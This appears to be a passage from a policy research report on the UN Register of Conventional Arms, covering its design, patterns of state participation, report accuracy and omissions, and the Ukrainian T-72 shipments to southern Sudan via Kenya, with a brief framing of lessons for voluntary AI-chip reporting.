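# Did the UN Register of Conventional Arms build confidence or restrain arms purchases, and what does its record suggest for voluntary reporting of AI hardware?

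## What the register asks of states and what it was meant to achieve

The United Nations Register of Conventional Arms (UNROCA) is a voluntary record of the major weapons that states sell, give or otherwise deliver to one another. Each year the UN asks its members how many tanks, warplanes, warships and other heavy arms they exported and imported in the previous calendar year, and it publishes the answers. The General Assembly set up the register on 9 December 1991, and the first reports, covering 1992, were due in April 1993.

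### The aims

The General Assembly approved the register by 150 votes to none at the end of 1991, the year of the Gulf War. Cuba and Iraq abstained, and 14 members, including China, did not vote, according to the UN General Assembly's voting record. In *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers*, Holtom, Mensah and Nicolin (2022) describe Iraq's invasion of Kuwait as the background to the vote. The League of Nations had already published yearbooks on the arms trade from 1925 to 1938, and in 1988 Colombia and Italy brought proposals to the General Assembly that led to the United Nations' *Study on ways and means of promoting transparency in international transfers* (1991). The study, which governmental experts completed in July 1991, recommended a universal register.

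The UN General Assembly founded the Register in 1991 with *Transparency in Armaments* (resolution 46/36 L), which declared its determination to prevent the "excessive and destabilizing accumulation of arms". In the operative part, the Assembly held that openness "would" enhance confidence between states, ease tensions and help governments to exercise restraint, meaning to forgo arms they would otherwise have bought, sold or produced. In the preamble, it said only that openness "could" enhance confidence and contribute to restraint.

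In *International transparency in arms procurement and military expenditure as confidence-building measures*, Wezeman and Wezeman also list contributing to preventive diplomacy among the register's main aims. The phrase "preventive diplomacy" does not appear in resolution 46/36 L. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), which collects the reports, uses it to describe the hope that they might reveal a dangerous build-up early enough for diplomats to act.

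The Assembly never defined "excessive". It called on states to exercise "due restraint", but the same resolution reaffirmed their right to self-defence and to acquire arms for it. So the register forbids nothing and sets no limits. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the register's creators hoped that openness would encourage restraint, partly because the public could put pressure on governments whose deals looked irresponsible.

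### One reporting year

For the round covering 2025 deliveries, UNODA (2026) wrote to every state's mission in New York on 18 February 2026 and asked for reports by 31 May (the original deadline was 30 April). An official in each capital gathers the figures and enters them through a password-protected website. An exporting state gives the number of items in each weapon category and the country that received them, and names the country of origin if it is not the exporter. An importing state gives the numbers and the supplier. Each delivery, which the UN calls a transfer, can therefore appear twice, and anyone can compare the two entries.

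The resolution asks states to report numbers by category but does not require them to name the model. Holtom and colleagues note that, for 2021, Belarus reported delivering four MiG-29 fighters to Serbia, while Russia reported 12 combat aircraft for Vietnam without naming the model. Both entries meet the Assembly's 1991 request, but the Russian one gives Vietnam's neighbours much less information because it omits the model.

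Seven categories make up the core of the register. The thresholds below are those of the 1991 resolution.

| Category | What counted in 1991 |
|---|---|
| Battle tanks | At least 16.5 tonnes unladen, with a main gun of at least 75 mm |
| Armoured combat vehicles | Space for a squad of four or more infantry, or a weapon of at least 20 mm, or an anti-tank missile launcher |
| Large-calibre artillery | Guns, howitzers, mortars and rocket systems of 100 mm and above |
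| Combat aircraft | Fixed-wing or variable-wing aircraft with missiles, rockets, bombs or guns |
| Attack helicopters | Helicopters with guided weapons and an integrated aiming system |
| Warships | Armed or military vessels and submarines of at least 850 tonnes |
| Missiles and missile systems | Range of at least 25 km, including the launchers |

A group of governmental experts (the expert group) reviews the register about every three years. The Assembly has amended some of these descriptions on its advice, and armed drones now count alongside combat aircraft and attack helicopters. The register still leaves out much military trade, including jet engines, radars and training contracts, all of which can change what an air force is able to do. The 1991 experts considered components, technical knowledge, services and prices, but suggested that a scheme might begin with basic facts such as supplier,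 recipient, type and quantity, because governments might refuse to report more on security or commercial grounds.

A state that neither exported nor imported anything in the seven categories can still take part by filing a nil return, a report that it had nothing to declare. If it expects no transfers for a while, it can file one valid for three years.

Small arms and light weapons, from pistols to portable anti-aircraft launchers, have a lesser status in the register. States have been able to report them since 2003, and the UN now asks governments "in a position to do so" to report them under its "Seven-Plus-One" formula. According to Wezeman and Wezeman, the UN added them largely to help against illicit trafficking, not to calm relations between states. The register had never been a tool against smuggling, and the UN General Assembly remarked in a companion to the resolution that created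 it, adopted the same month as part of *General and complete disarmament* (1991), that the illicit trade "defies transparency" and that a transfers register could not capture it.

States may also report two optional items: holdings, the weapons a state already owns, and national production, the weapons it buys from its own industry. The Assembly "called upon" states to report transfers but only "invited" them to add these items. The wording has since become slightly stronger. UNODA's request for 2024 data still invited states to provide the information, but the 2026 letter quotes a newer resolution that "calls upon" them to do so voluntarily. Making these items optional treats countries unequally, because a state that imports its tanks shows its neighbours every new one, while a state that builds its own can report faithfully for decades without mentioning any. The 1991 experts advised that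 the register would do more good if states later reported holdings and procurement too, particularly where they differ in how much they depend on imports.

The UN then publishes what it receives. The Secretary-General has issued the reports in an annual document, one of which (United Nations, 2025) runs to 157 pages, and UNODA puts them in an online database. There are no inspections. The United Nations experts proposed a voluntary start, with no agreement to sign and no formal commitment, and left a consultative commission or verification of the data to "the longer term". If an exporter reports sending 20 tanks and the importer reports receiving 12, the UN records both figures. A state faces no penalty for reporting late, inaccurately or not at all.

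Reporting is also slow. States report deliveries, not contracts, so an order need not appear in the register until after the weapons have arrived. A tank that crossed a border in early January 2025 did not have to be reported until the end of May 2026, almost 17 months later. This is an odd design for a scheme meant to give early warning, although the experts did suggest that the prospect of publicity alone might change how governments behave.

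### The security dilemma

The argument that a list of past arms deliveries can make states safer starts from what scholars of international relations call the security dilemma. Suppose two neighbours, A and B, distrust each other, and A buys 40 fighters because it fears an air attack. B can see the aircraft but not the motive, and fighters that guard a border can also bomb targets across it. So B buys 60. A takes this as proof that it was right to worry, and orders more. Neither government wanted a war, but both end up poorer and less secure than when they began. The UN's experts likewise noted that what one state does to meet its own security needs may look to its neighbours like a reason to arm.

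B is uncertain how much A is buying and what A intends to do with it. A register gives direct information only about the quantity. The experts thought it could also indicate intentions, since a government that volunteers its figures signals that it has less to hide and may be ready to talk. This makes the register a confidence-building measure, a step states take to lower the fear of attack by showing each other what they are doing.

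Reported figures can lead a state to buy fewer arms or more, depending on what it expected. Suppose A is importing 40 fighters. If B had feared 80, an honest report may lead it to trim its plans. If B had guessed 20, the same report may lead it to buy more. If B's intelligence service had already counted 40, the report changes nothing. Openness therefore slows an arms race only where exaggerated fears were driving it. The United Nations experts acknowledged that states would be unlikely to hold back if they learned only that a potential enemy was growing much stronger, and that in some cases the information could lead to purchases that would not otherwise have happened. They added that even alarming news might do some good if it led governments to negotiate. The Assembly left these caveats out of its resolution.

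### The chain of effects

For the register to reduce arms purchases by way of confidence, five things have to happen in turn.

1. States report. At a minimum, either the worried country's rival or the rival's suppliers must file.
2. The reports are accurate, so that 40 aircraft delivered are 40 aircraft declared.
3. They include the transfers that matter, meaning those that neighbours lose sleep over. A complete account of Belgium's imports does nothing for a standoff in the Gulf.
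4. Rivals learn something from the reports and believe it. A defence ministry with good satellites may learn nothing new, and one that suspects cheating has no inspector to ask.
5. Somebody buys, sells or produces less as a result.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so the whole sequence is less likely to succeed than any single step. If, for illustration, each of the five steps had an 80% chance of success once the previous ones had succeeded, the whole sequence would succeed about one time in three (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). A voluntary scheme for reporting AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models, would depend on much the same sequence if its purpose were to calm a race between rivals.

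Reporting could also work without every step in the chain. Voters, journalists or members of parliament may read that their own government has armed a dictator and force it to stop, even if rival states don't believe the reports. The experts called this a "widely held assumption" about how openness restrains governments. They also hoped that reporting would help lead to binding limits. They pointed to Europe, where states agreed in 1986 to be more open about some of their military activities and by 1990 had a treaty that cut tanks, artillery and aircraft. Both routes still need accurate reports that include the controversial deals.

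### Participation and effect

The UN usually cites participation as evidence of success, meaning the number of states that file a report in a given year, whatever it contains. UNODA often mentions that 175 states have reported at least once. This is evidence only about the first step in the chain. A country with no arms trade can easily file a nil return. Countries on good terms with their neighbours have little to lose by reporting, so a long list of participants may mostly show which states already felt safe. A government can also declare every import on time and keep buying arms as fast as its budget allows.

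Measuring the register's effect requires a comparison with what would have happened without it, which is hard to make. The experts observed that world arms transfers had already begun to shrink in the late 1980s, before the register existed, as the Cold War wound down. Purchases would probably have fallen after 1992 anyway, so a fall alone does not show that the register had an effect. There is also no clean control group, because the UN made the same request of every member at the same time and states chose whether to answer.

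Researchers can make weaker comparisons, such as whether pairs of rivals that both report behave differently from similar pairs that do not, or whether a state's imports change after its neighbour starts reporting. A minister's statement, a planning document or a parliamentary record may be better evidence than either comparison if it shows that a government revised an estimate or dropped an order because of something it read in the register.

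It is also easy to mistake use of the register for an effect on the arms trade. In 2008 pirates seized a ship carrying arms from Ukraine to Kenya. Ukraine had recently reported deliveries of tanks, artillery and small arms to Kenya, and investigators working with journalists and the UN concluded that at least some of these weapons had gone on to South Sudan. Holtom and colleagues credit Ukraine's report with informing confidential talks between governments and making a public debate possible. The register was clearly used, but the hijacking itself had drawn attention to the cargo, and the episode doesn't show whether Kenya, South Sudan or Ukraine traded fewer weapons afterwards.

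### SIPRI's database as an outside check

Checking whether the reports are accurate and complete requires a second list that governments did not write. The main one is the Arms Transfers Database of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The World Peace Foundation's *Just how big is the international arms trade?* calls it the most widely cited source on the subject and the one that researchers generally accept as most authoritative. Wezeman (2015), who works on the database, said in a set of slides that it covered every international transfer of major weapons since 1950, to all countries and to rebel groups, in more than 39,000 records of individual deals.

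SIPRI's staff work from open sources. According to SIPRI's *Sources and methods*, they record a deal only after verifying reliable information that a buyer has placed an order or that deliveries have begun. Comparing their records with a government's report reveals missing or understated entries. For instance, the United States reported delivering 44 combat aircraft to seven countries in 2022, but Wezeman and Wezeman found public evidence of at least 17 more, 12 of them for Qatar.

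SIPRI measures the arms trade as a whole in its own unit, the trend-indicator value. This unit gives similar weapons a similar value whatever the buyer paid, so a fighter given as aid counts as much as the same fighter sold at full price. It measures the volume of weapons transferred, so researchers can use it to describe a share of the arms trade "by volume". SIPRI's *Sources and methods for arms transfers data* warns against comparing it with financial figures.

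The check has limits. SIPRI applies its own definition of a major weapon, so some mismatches with the register reflect different definitions rather than false reports. When SIPRI's public source for an entry is a government's own declaration, the two lists are not independent. A transfer that both governments kept secret would be missing from SIPRI's records too.

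## How many states report, and how accurate their reports are

### Participation since 1993

The number of states reporting rose slowly through the 1990s, peaked at about 125 in the early 2000s, and then fell by two-thirds to a low in 2021. It has since recovered more than a third of that loss, so the register is no longer in steady decline.

Published totals differ mostly because authors count reports differently. Some count by the year in which states filed, others by the year in which the weapons were delivered, normally one year earlier. Wezeman and Wezeman give a record low of 41 for 2021, counting reports filed that year, which mostly concern deliveries in 2020. Holtom and colleagues also give 41 for 2021, but the match is a coincidence, because they counted reports about 2021 deliveries that had reached the UN's online database by the end of September 2022.

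Totals also grow as late reports come in. Nijs (2026), in *Status of Reporting*, a presentation for the secretariat of the Arms Trade Treaty, counted 65 reports about 2021 deliveries as of August 2026. (The treaty, in force since December 2014, obliges its parties to report arms exports and imports each year.)

No official list is complete either. UNODA has posted some reports separately because technical faults kept them out of its online database. In September 2015 SIPRI (2015) found 31 reports on the register's website, 11 of which did not appear in the Secretary-General's annual document. Totals differ even for the peak year. SIPRI counted 126 reports, while *Reporting to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms for 2017* (Wezeman 2019) gives 124, probably because the later count excludes the Cook Islands and Niue, which are not UN members.

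*Developing the UN Register* (Chalmers and Greene, 1997) counts reports from the early years by when states filed them. By that count, 82 states had reported by mid-November 1993, and 92 reported in 1996. The table below counts reports by the year of the deliveries they cover. Its figures for 2014 to 2018 come from Bromley and Wezeman's *Transparency in arms transfers*, a chapter section in SIPRI's yearbook.

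| Year of deliveries | Reports | Source and date of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 124 | Wezeman, 2019 |
| 2013 | 62 | Wezeman, 2019 |
| 2014 | 56 | Bromley and Wezeman, end of 2019 |
| 2015 | 55 | same |
| 2016 | 46 | same |
| 2017 | 51 | same |
| 2018 | 35 | same, with late reports still to come |
| 2020 | 41 | Wezeman and Wezeman, reports filed in 2021 |
| 2021 | 65 | Nijs, August 2026 |
| 2022 | 79 | same |
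| 2023 | 72 | same |
| 2024 | 76 | same |
| 2025 | 72 | same, less than three months after the deadline |

The older rows have had more time to collect late reports than the newest one, so the fairest comparison is between two years at a similar stage. The online database held 41 reports on 2021 deliveries four months after the deadline. It held 68 on 2025 deliveries less than three months after the deadline, and UNODA's website had four more. Counts by year of filing show a similar recovery, with 41 reports in 2021, 56 in 2022 and 70 in 2023. Reporting has risen, but the 72 reports on 2025 deliveries came from only 37% of the UN's 193 members.

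UNODA had made a special effort to recruit states, and Wezeman and Wezeman attribute most of the increase between 2022 and 2023 to ten additional countries in the Americas. Filing also became easier, because since 2021 parties to the Arms Trade Treaty can have its secretariat forward their annual treaty reports to the UN to serve as register reports too. Nijs counted 31 of 80 treaty reports forwarded this way for 2021 and 41 of 70 for 2025.

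Some of those states would have filed with the register anyway. In October 2022 Holtom and colleagues found that 11 of the first 18 states to use the option were apparently already in the UN's figures. Still, as many as 41 of the 72 reports for 2025 may be copies of reports that a treaty required. Copying makes the register less accurate because the treaty, unlike the register, lets states report exports they authorised instead of those they delivered, and money values instead of numbers of items.

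### Nil returns

Most of the reports that disappeared after the early 2000s were nil returns, which declare no arms transfers. Holtom and colleagues, citing the UN's expert group, say nil returns made up an average of 59% of reports in 2000–2003 and 10% for 2020.

By a rough calculation, the drop in nil returns explains about 85% of the fall in reporting. Suppose 120 states a year reported in the early 2000s, of which about 71 filed nil returns and 49 declared weapons. Of the 41 reports filed in 2021, about four were nil returns and 37 declared weapons. The total therefore fell by 79, and nil returns made up 67 of that. The number of states that declared weapons fell by only about a quarter.

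The share varied widely in between. SIPRI put it at 23% for 2014, 32% for 2015 and 6% for 2016, when it found only two nil returns. With so few reports, a handful of small countries can change the share substantially.

To explain why states stopped reporting, the 2022 expert group pointed to governments with too few staff to compile the figures, a growing number of other reporting duties, and ministries that worry more about terrorism and organised crime than about tanks. Chalmers and Greene had already suspected in 1997 that Latin American and Caribbean states with little arms trade might not see the point of filing an empty form every year.

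UNODA says nil returns matter because they allow a truly global picture, and Chalmers and Greene thought they also signalled political support for the register. Both reasons have some merit, but Luxembourg's nil return for 2017 probably did little to reassure other governments, which had little reason to worry about Luxembourg. A nil return from a country in a tense region would be worth more to its neighbours, provided they could trust it.

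For 2017, exporters named 86 states as recipients of their weapons. Wezeman found that 33 of the 86 had filed reports, and that 15 of those 33 had declared no imports, contradicting the exporters' reports. Some of these contradictions are innocent, because exporters also listed museum pieces and other items that the recipient had no reason to declare.

### Exporters report, importers often do not

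The large exporters have a good record of filing. According to Holtom and colleagues, all 20 of the largest exporters of 1992–2021 have reported at least once, and half reported for at least 27 of the 30 years. At least eight of the ten largest exporters took part each year from 2013 to 2017.

Even major exporters sometimes fail to report. Russia, the second-largest, did not report for 2022, and had previously missed only the report for 2011. Israel and France had not reported for 2018 by the end of 2019, although both had reported for almost every other year. The United States, the largest exporter, failed to report in 2022 because of staffing problems, then filed for both 2021 and 2022 the following year. Given that, it isn't surprising that Honduras also misses deadlines for lack of staff.

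Large importers have been much less reliable. Chalmers and Greene counted 20 of the 25 largest as regular participants in the mid-1990s. Of the ten largest importers in 2013–17, only Australia, China and India reported for 2017. Those three accounted for 20% of the world's imports over the five years, and all ten for 52%. Participation had improved by the report for 2022, when six of the ten largest importers took part and Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Egypt and Pakistan did not.

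- Saudi Arabia has never reported.
- Egypt has reported once, for 1992.
- Qatar has reported three times. SIPRI noted that its submission for 2013 had no data in it, only a statement that Qatar was not trying to stockpile more weapons than it needed.
- Pakistan has reported 22 times, but not since its report for 2015.

Qatar's statement shows how little a state has to do to count as a participant. Pakistan's case is different, because a government that filed 22 times clearly knows how to report.

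Some states don't report for political reasons. In the 1990s members of the Arab League did not take part and complained that the register left out nuclear warheads. Holtom told the news agency IPS (*U.N. Prepares for Overhaul of Arms Trade Reporting*, 2014) that a "culture of secrecy" made a number of importers in the Middle East and Africa unwilling to publish anything.

Secrecy explains missing reports less well in South East Asia. SIPRI's *Transparency in Armaments in South East Asia* (2024) describes states that reported at high rates for two decades and then mostly stopped. When they do report, they give all the required information on their imports and often more. They also do not see the register's bias against importing states as a serious obstacle to its goal. Their officials struggle with staff turnover, a lack of training and the short time between the UN's request and the deadline.

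Many governments have the figures ready but do not send them to the UN. Bromley and Wezeman found that 33 states reported to the Arms Trade Treaty for 2018 but not to the register. They also looked at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a regional security body whose members agreed in 1997 to share their register reports with one another. Thirty-four members did so for 2018, but 17 of them never sent the report to the register itself. Secrecy can't have stopped those 17, because the OSCE publishes what it receives, and neither can the work of compiling the data, which they had already done. The cause looks more like neglect, which is easier to fix than a policy of silence. That may be why participation recovered once UNODA tried harder.

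### The claim that the register covers 90% of the trade

Despite low participation, UNODA estimates that the register captures around 90% of the volume of the global arms trade, because the largest exporters report fairly consistently. Its earlier estimate was over 90%. Both figures refer to coverage, the share of the trade that at least one of the two parties reports, so reports from a few dozen states could in principle be enough to reach them.

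Wezeman tested the UN's claim that exporters' reports cover over 90% of the arms trade, using the reports for 2017. SIPRI's database attributes 89% of world exports in 2013–17 to the ten largest exporters. All of them except Israel reported for 2017, and those nine accounted for 86% of world exports. Because some smaller exporters also reported, Wezeman concluded that the UN's figure was plausible. Importers' reports covered "substantially less than 50 per cent" of the trade.

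The test can overstate coverage because it credits a government with all of its exports once it files a report, even if the report leaves some out. The US report for 2022 listed 44 combat aircraft and omitted at least 17, so it covered at most 72% of those the United States delivered. The 90% figure is therefore better read as an upper limit. If reporting exporters left out a tenth of what they shipped, for example, and importers didn't fill the gaps, coverage would be 81%.

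The share of trade that the register can cover also changes from year to year, because it depends heavily on whether a few governments report. SIPRI (2026) puts the United States' share of world arms exports in 2021–25 at 42%. Until the United States filed its late report on 2021 deliveries, the register could cover only about 58% of that year's trade, plus whatever US customers had declared. The figures for 2022 are also incomplete because Russia did not report.

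It is not entirely clear what the 90% is a percentage of. UNODA refers to the global arms trade, but the UN asks states mainly about seven categories of major weapons. In the foreword to the 2000 expert group's report, the United Nations claimed that the Register covered the "great bulk" of trade in those categories, which is vaguer and easier to defend.

The share of the trade that states report is much larger than the share for which anyone can check the reports. Suppose exporters report 85% of the trade by volume and importers report 40%, and an exporter's decision to report a delivery is independent of the importer's. These numbers are invented, but they are not far from the estimates above.

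- Neither side reports 0.15 × 0.60 = 9% of the trade, so 91% is visible.
- Both sides report 0.85 × 0.40 = 34%, and this is the only part that anyone can cross-check.
- The remaining 57% rests on the word of one government.

Exporters and importers probably don't decide independently whether to report, though it is convenient to assume they do. If exporters that don't report tend to sell to importers that don't report, the share of trade reported by at least one side falls towards 85%, and the share reported by both, which can be checked, rises towards 40%. If importers that don't report mostly buy from exporters that do, the share reported by at least one side rises towards 100% and the share that can be checked falls towards 25%. In any case, the share that can be checked cannot exceed 40%, because importers report no more than that, so a register can cover nearly the whole trade and still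 leave most of it unconfirmed.

### Comparing the two sides of a delivery

According to a 2022 extract in the GunPolicy.org literature library, UNODA has presented the double entry as "a built-in verification mechanism" while admitting that not all reported transfers match. The match rate is the share of transfers reported by one side that the other side reports in the same way. Wezeman's figures for 2017 show how to calculate it. They count lines, each of which is a single entry such as 23 tanks from Poland to Czechia.

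1. Take everything the exporters declared. For 2017 this was 306 lines from 29 states.
2. Remove the lines that cannot or should not have a counterpart. Wezeman found 78 that fell outside the register's definitions, had no military use or gave a mistaken number of units, and another six from Italy that named no recipient. This leaves 222.
3. Remove the lines with no importer's report to set against them, of which there were 141. This leaves 81, or 36% of the relevant lines.
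4. Look for the importer's version of each remaining line. Wezeman found one for 20 of the 81, a match rate of 25%.

Wezeman counted matches leniently, accepting numbers that differed by up to 25% and, where a government gave no description of the weapon, roughly equal totals in the same category. Starting from the importers' reports gives a higher match rate of 38%. Importers declared 83 lines, of which an exporter's report could have confirmed 53, and the same 20 matched.

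A few large missile deliveries raise the share of exports that match importers' reports when one counts weapons instead of lines. Exporters declared 4,601 weapons other than missiles and launchers for 2017, and importers' reports matched 141 of them, about 3%. The matches included 23 of 179 combat aircraft, but none of the 154 attack helicopters or 19 warships. Most of this gap comes from importers that did not file at all, so the low figure shows that very few of the declared weapons were confirmed, not that exporters were wrong 97% of the time.

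Chalmers and Greene compared exporters' and importers' reports filed in 1997. Exporters listed 152 transfers, 96 of them to states that had also filed, and 40 of those 96 matched. The United States had the lowest match rate among the significant exporters, at 18%. In an initial review of the reports filed in 2015, SIPRI found 50 transfers for which both states had filed reports. Five matched exactly, six appeared in both reports with different numbers, and 39 appeared in only one.

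| Deliveries in | Could be compared | Matched | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 96 exporters' entries | 40 | 42% |
| 2014 | 50 cases from either side | 5 exactly | 10% |
| 2017 | 81 exporters' lines | 20 | 25% |
| 2017 | 53 importers' lines | 20 | 38% |

These figures can't safely be read as a trend, because the studies used different tests. SIPRI counted only exact matches and pooled the entries of exporters and importers, which lowers the rate. The 1996 and 2017 figures for exporters were produced by the most similar methods, and they suggest that matching got worse, or at least did not improve, over 20 years of practice. Fewer than half of the comparable entries matched in every study.

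Two governments' reports of the same transfer can differ without either government lying. Governments interpret the seven categories differently, and one may date a transfer to December and the other to January. They also disagree about what counts as a transfer. The United States does not count weapons it leases or lends, since it still owns them, but the country receiving them often does. Such disagreements may explain some of the American record, although Chalmers and Greene blamed bureaucratic obstacles in Washington.

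Comparing world totals is even less informative than comparing lines, because exporters file more often than importers do. IPS reported that, according to the register, states exported 760 battle tanks in 2012 and imported only 446. A gap of this kind would appear even if every report filed were perfect.

Matching reports are also weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem. Chalmers and Greene pointed out that two governments whose figures always agree may have settled them in advance, and they thought a certain number of discrepancies healthy. And if both governments leave out a transfer, comparing their reports won't reveal it. Officials announced in mid-2017 that Russia had delivered at least four T-72B3 tanks to Belarus, which used them in an exercise a few months later. Both countries reported to the register for 2017, but neither mentioned the tanks. Wezeman caught the omission because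 the delivery was already public.

### What governments leave out or get wrong

Some of the worst omissions are by the largest exporters. Russia delivered up to 15 MiG-29M fighters and up to 15 Ka-52 attack helicopters to Egypt in 2017. The manufacturer and the Russian presidential office had both made the deliveries public, but Russia left them out of its report, and Egypt didn't file one. The United States reported the first 18 of 36 Apache attack helicopters for South Korea in 2016, then omitted the other 18 in 2017, along with three for Indonesia.

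SIPRI found the same carelessness in earlier American reports. For 2013 the United States declared 20 F-16 fighters for Egypt, but had delivered only eight before it suspended most military aid. For 2014 it left out 12 F-16s for Oman and reported anti-ship missiles for India's new patrol aircraft, but not the aircraft themselves. It did report a Second World War fighter that went to a British museum.

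These errors probably came from sloppy compilation rather than concealment, since other parts of the US government, or the companies that built the weapons, had published every one of the missing transfers. The errors are fairly harmless for an analyst with other sources, but a government that relied on the register alone would have been misled, and in the Egyptian case it would have overestimated the threat.

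Other governments report many items that don't matter. Ireland listed six machine guns as battle tanks. About a quarter of all entries for 2017, from exporters and importers alike, were for items that fell outside the register's definitions or had no military use. Only two of the 35 export entries in Britain's report for 2014 had real military or political significance. The more important one listed eight Typhoon fighters for Saudi Arabia, but the manufacturer said it had delivered 11. The British government explained elsewhere that it reports an annual average based on multi-year licences, not actual deliveries.

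Misunderstandings can be much bigger than that. Turkmenistan declared in 1997 that it had exported 530 tanks and 134 combat aircraft to Russia, but Russia reported receiving none. Chalmers and Greene suspected that Turkmenistan had entered an inventory of its own armed forces in the wrong column. India left out the tanks and combat aircraft that it assembles from Russian kits or builds under licence. It does not report national production either, so these weapons appeared nowhere in the Register.

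Deliberate secrecy is easiest to see in the category for missiles and launchers. For 2017 China reported an export of missiles or launchers to Pakistan and gave the number as "Not declared". Sweden named the system in its entries but marked the number as classified. Australia also withheld the number it had received from the United States, which then reported it as four. Wezeman explains that states are reluctant because missiles are ammunition, and a country's stock of ammunition often reveals more about how it could fight than its number of launchers or aircraft.

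China and Russia omit the weapon's model from their export reports, and Holtom and colleagues say the two countries' approach has not changed in 30 years. The omission makes it easier for exporters' and importers' reports to match, since a report of 12 aircraft exported agrees with a report of 12 aircraft imported whatever the model. Other states have become more open. In 1997 the United States was the only Western country that refused to name the types it exported, but by 2015 it named them in most cases.

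Despite these faults, the reports sometimes contain facts that no other public source has. Half of the exporters' entries for 2017, 153 of 306, were for deliveries to states that had not filed reports. Analysts already knew of many of these deals, but the register often gave more exact numbers, and in some cases it was the first public record of the transfer. A substantial part of what China and Russia have declared over the years had not been public before. France's report for 2017, which listed more than 600 armoured combat vehicles for nine countries, also included previously unpublished numbers.

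## Whether the most worrying transfers went unreported

UNODA estimates that the register covers about 90% of the arms trade, but that is not very reassuring if the missing 10% consists of the deliveries that neighbours fear. There are good reasons to suspect that it does, because each government decides for itself what to report, no inspector checks the decision, and governments have the most reason to leave out the most alarming deliveries.

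A state that breaks an embargo would incriminate itself by reporting. The Security Council forbids North Korea to export arms, so if Russia reported the North Korean missiles it fired at Ukraine, it would be admitting that it broke resolutions it voted for. A state at war has a more defensible reason for secrecy, since a list of its imports helps the enemy. Democracies share this concern. Holtom and colleagues note that Germany at first gave no details of the weapons it sent Ukraine in 2022, and they thought Ukraine's other suppliers might also prefer to keep the details private. Asking both exporters and importers to report doesn't help much either, because both sides of a covert deal usually want it kept secret. On this view, the register mostly records sales that governments had already announced and deliveries that nobody objected to, and it misses the weapons that prolong wars.

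The 90% figure can't refute this. Suppose the register covers 91% of the trade overall, and a tenth of the trade is worrying. If the register covers only 20% of that tenth, it must cover

(0.91 − 0.10 × 0.20) / 0.90 ≈ 0.989

or about 99% of everything else. Coverage of the worrying tenth could even fall to 10% before the total had to drop below 91%. And if only 5% of the trade is worrying, the register could miss all of it and still reach 95%.

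The arithmetic shows only that such a pattern is possible. Exporters also leave out many harmless deliveries, so 99% coverage of the rest is hard to believe. Either the overall figure is too high or somewhat more than 20% of the worrying tenth was reported. We need to examine actual cases to find out which.

"Worrying" also needs a fixed meaning, or critics can apply it to any omission after the fact. A transfer can reasonably be called worrying if the recipient was at war or arming against a particular opponent, if the delivery broke an embargo or a peace agreement, or if the parties disguised who was getting the weapons. A state has hidden such a transfer from the register only if the weapons belong to one of the seven categories. If the selective-reporting argument is right, worrying transfers should be missing more often than routine ones. Known cases can test this only imperfectly, because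 transfers that both governments kept completely secret can't be studied.

### Ukraine's tanks for southern Sudan

A 2005 peace agreement ended the civil war between northern and southern Sudan. It gave the south its own government and let it keep its army, the Sudan People's Liberation Army (SPLA). The south needed the approval of a joint board to acquire weapons, and the northern army held half the seats on that board. According to Small Arms Survey's *Reaching for the gun* (2012), the SPLA expected the north to veto any request, so it never made one and bought weapons in secret.

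In *Skirting the Law*, the Small Arms Survey, a research institute in Geneva, traced three contracts that a Ukrainian state arms exporter signed between December 2006 and May 2008. The paperwork carried the label "MOD/GOSS", where GOSS stands for the Government of Southern Sudan. The contracts covered T-72 tanks, rocket launchers, anti-aircraft guns, assault rifles and nearly 14,000 rounds of tank ammunition. Southern Sudan has no coast, so three ships carried the weapons to Mombasa in Kenya, and trains and lorries took them onward.

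The first ship left Ukraine in September 2007 and the second in December. Ukraine reported both shipments to the UN. Its return for 2007 listed 77 T-72 tanks, artillery, 405 grenade launchers and 40,000 automatic rifles and submachine guns, all for Kenya. The return appeared exemplary because it named the type of tank and included small arms, which Ukraine could have left out.

Somali pirates seized the third ship, the *Faina*, on 25 September 2008, with 33 more T-72s aboard. The next day, Kenya sent the UN its own report for 2007, a nil return, according to the Sunday Nation's *Report reveals arms imports*. Kenya had filed only nil returns since the register began.

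Kenyan officials were telling the press that the tanks on the *Faina* belonged to the Kenyan army, as part of a larger deal that had already brought in tanks during 2007. But they had just told the UN that Kenya imported no weapons in 2007, and the two statements could not both be true. If the tanks were only passing through Kenya, the nil return was closer to the truth about them than the press statements were. It was probably wrong anyway, since the Sunday Nation also reported 15 fighter jets from Jordan. A government spokesman told the newspaper that any purchases would appear in the following year's report. Apparently they didn't, since SIPRI's *Arms Flows to Sub-Saharan Africa* found that no recipient in the region had reported any of the tanks that exporters listed for 2005–2009.

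The US Navy, which was watching the hijacked ship, said that its cargo was bound for southern Sudan. *The Risk of Diversion of Ukrainian Arms Exports in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Holtom, 2011) reports that Kenya, Ukraine and the southern government all denied this. In October 2008 the Institute for Security Studies (ISS), a South African think tank, saw no irrefutable evidence for either story. ISS's *Pirated Ship and the Veiled International Arms Trade* (2008) also pointed out that a delivery to the south would have broken the peace agreement but not the UN embargo, which covered only Darfur, in Sudan's west.

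The evidence then piled up against the denials.

- Gelfand and Puccioni, in *IMINT tracks T-72 tanks towards South Sudan*, reported that the ship's freight manifest named the southern government as the recipient. The Small Arms Survey's later account is that the manifest named Kenya's defence ministry and the contract named the south.
- Satellite images showed vehicles the size of T-72s at military sites near Juba, the southern capital.
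- Kenya claimed to be replacing its British-built tanks with T-72s, but in May 2007, after Ukraine had signed the tank contract, it imported 2,000 shells that fitted only the old ones.
- In a leaked American cable from July 2009, a southern minister admitted pressing Kenya to hurry up with the *Faina*'s tanks.

The last of those tanks reached South Sudan by late November 2011, four months after it became independent. The SPLA sent most of them to Mayom, less than 100 km from a Sudanese province where a proxy war had broken out that June. Amnesty International's *South Sudan*, a briefing on the fighting around Mayom in 2011, traced the tanks to the same three ships.

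Ukraine's report gave the correct supplier, model and number of tanks, but it named Kenya as the recipient instead of Juba. The government in Khartoum most needed to know the recipient, because 77 tanks were a serious concern to Sudan in Juba but not in Kenya. A Sudanese officer who trusted the register would have recorded the tanks under the wrong country, so in this respect the report was worse than no report.

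The UN's export form has a column for an intermediate location, where Ukraine could have listed Kenya. But southern Sudan was not yet a state, so Ukraine would have had to name Sudan as the final importer. The SPLA was arming against Sudan's government, which explains why nobody filled in the form that way.

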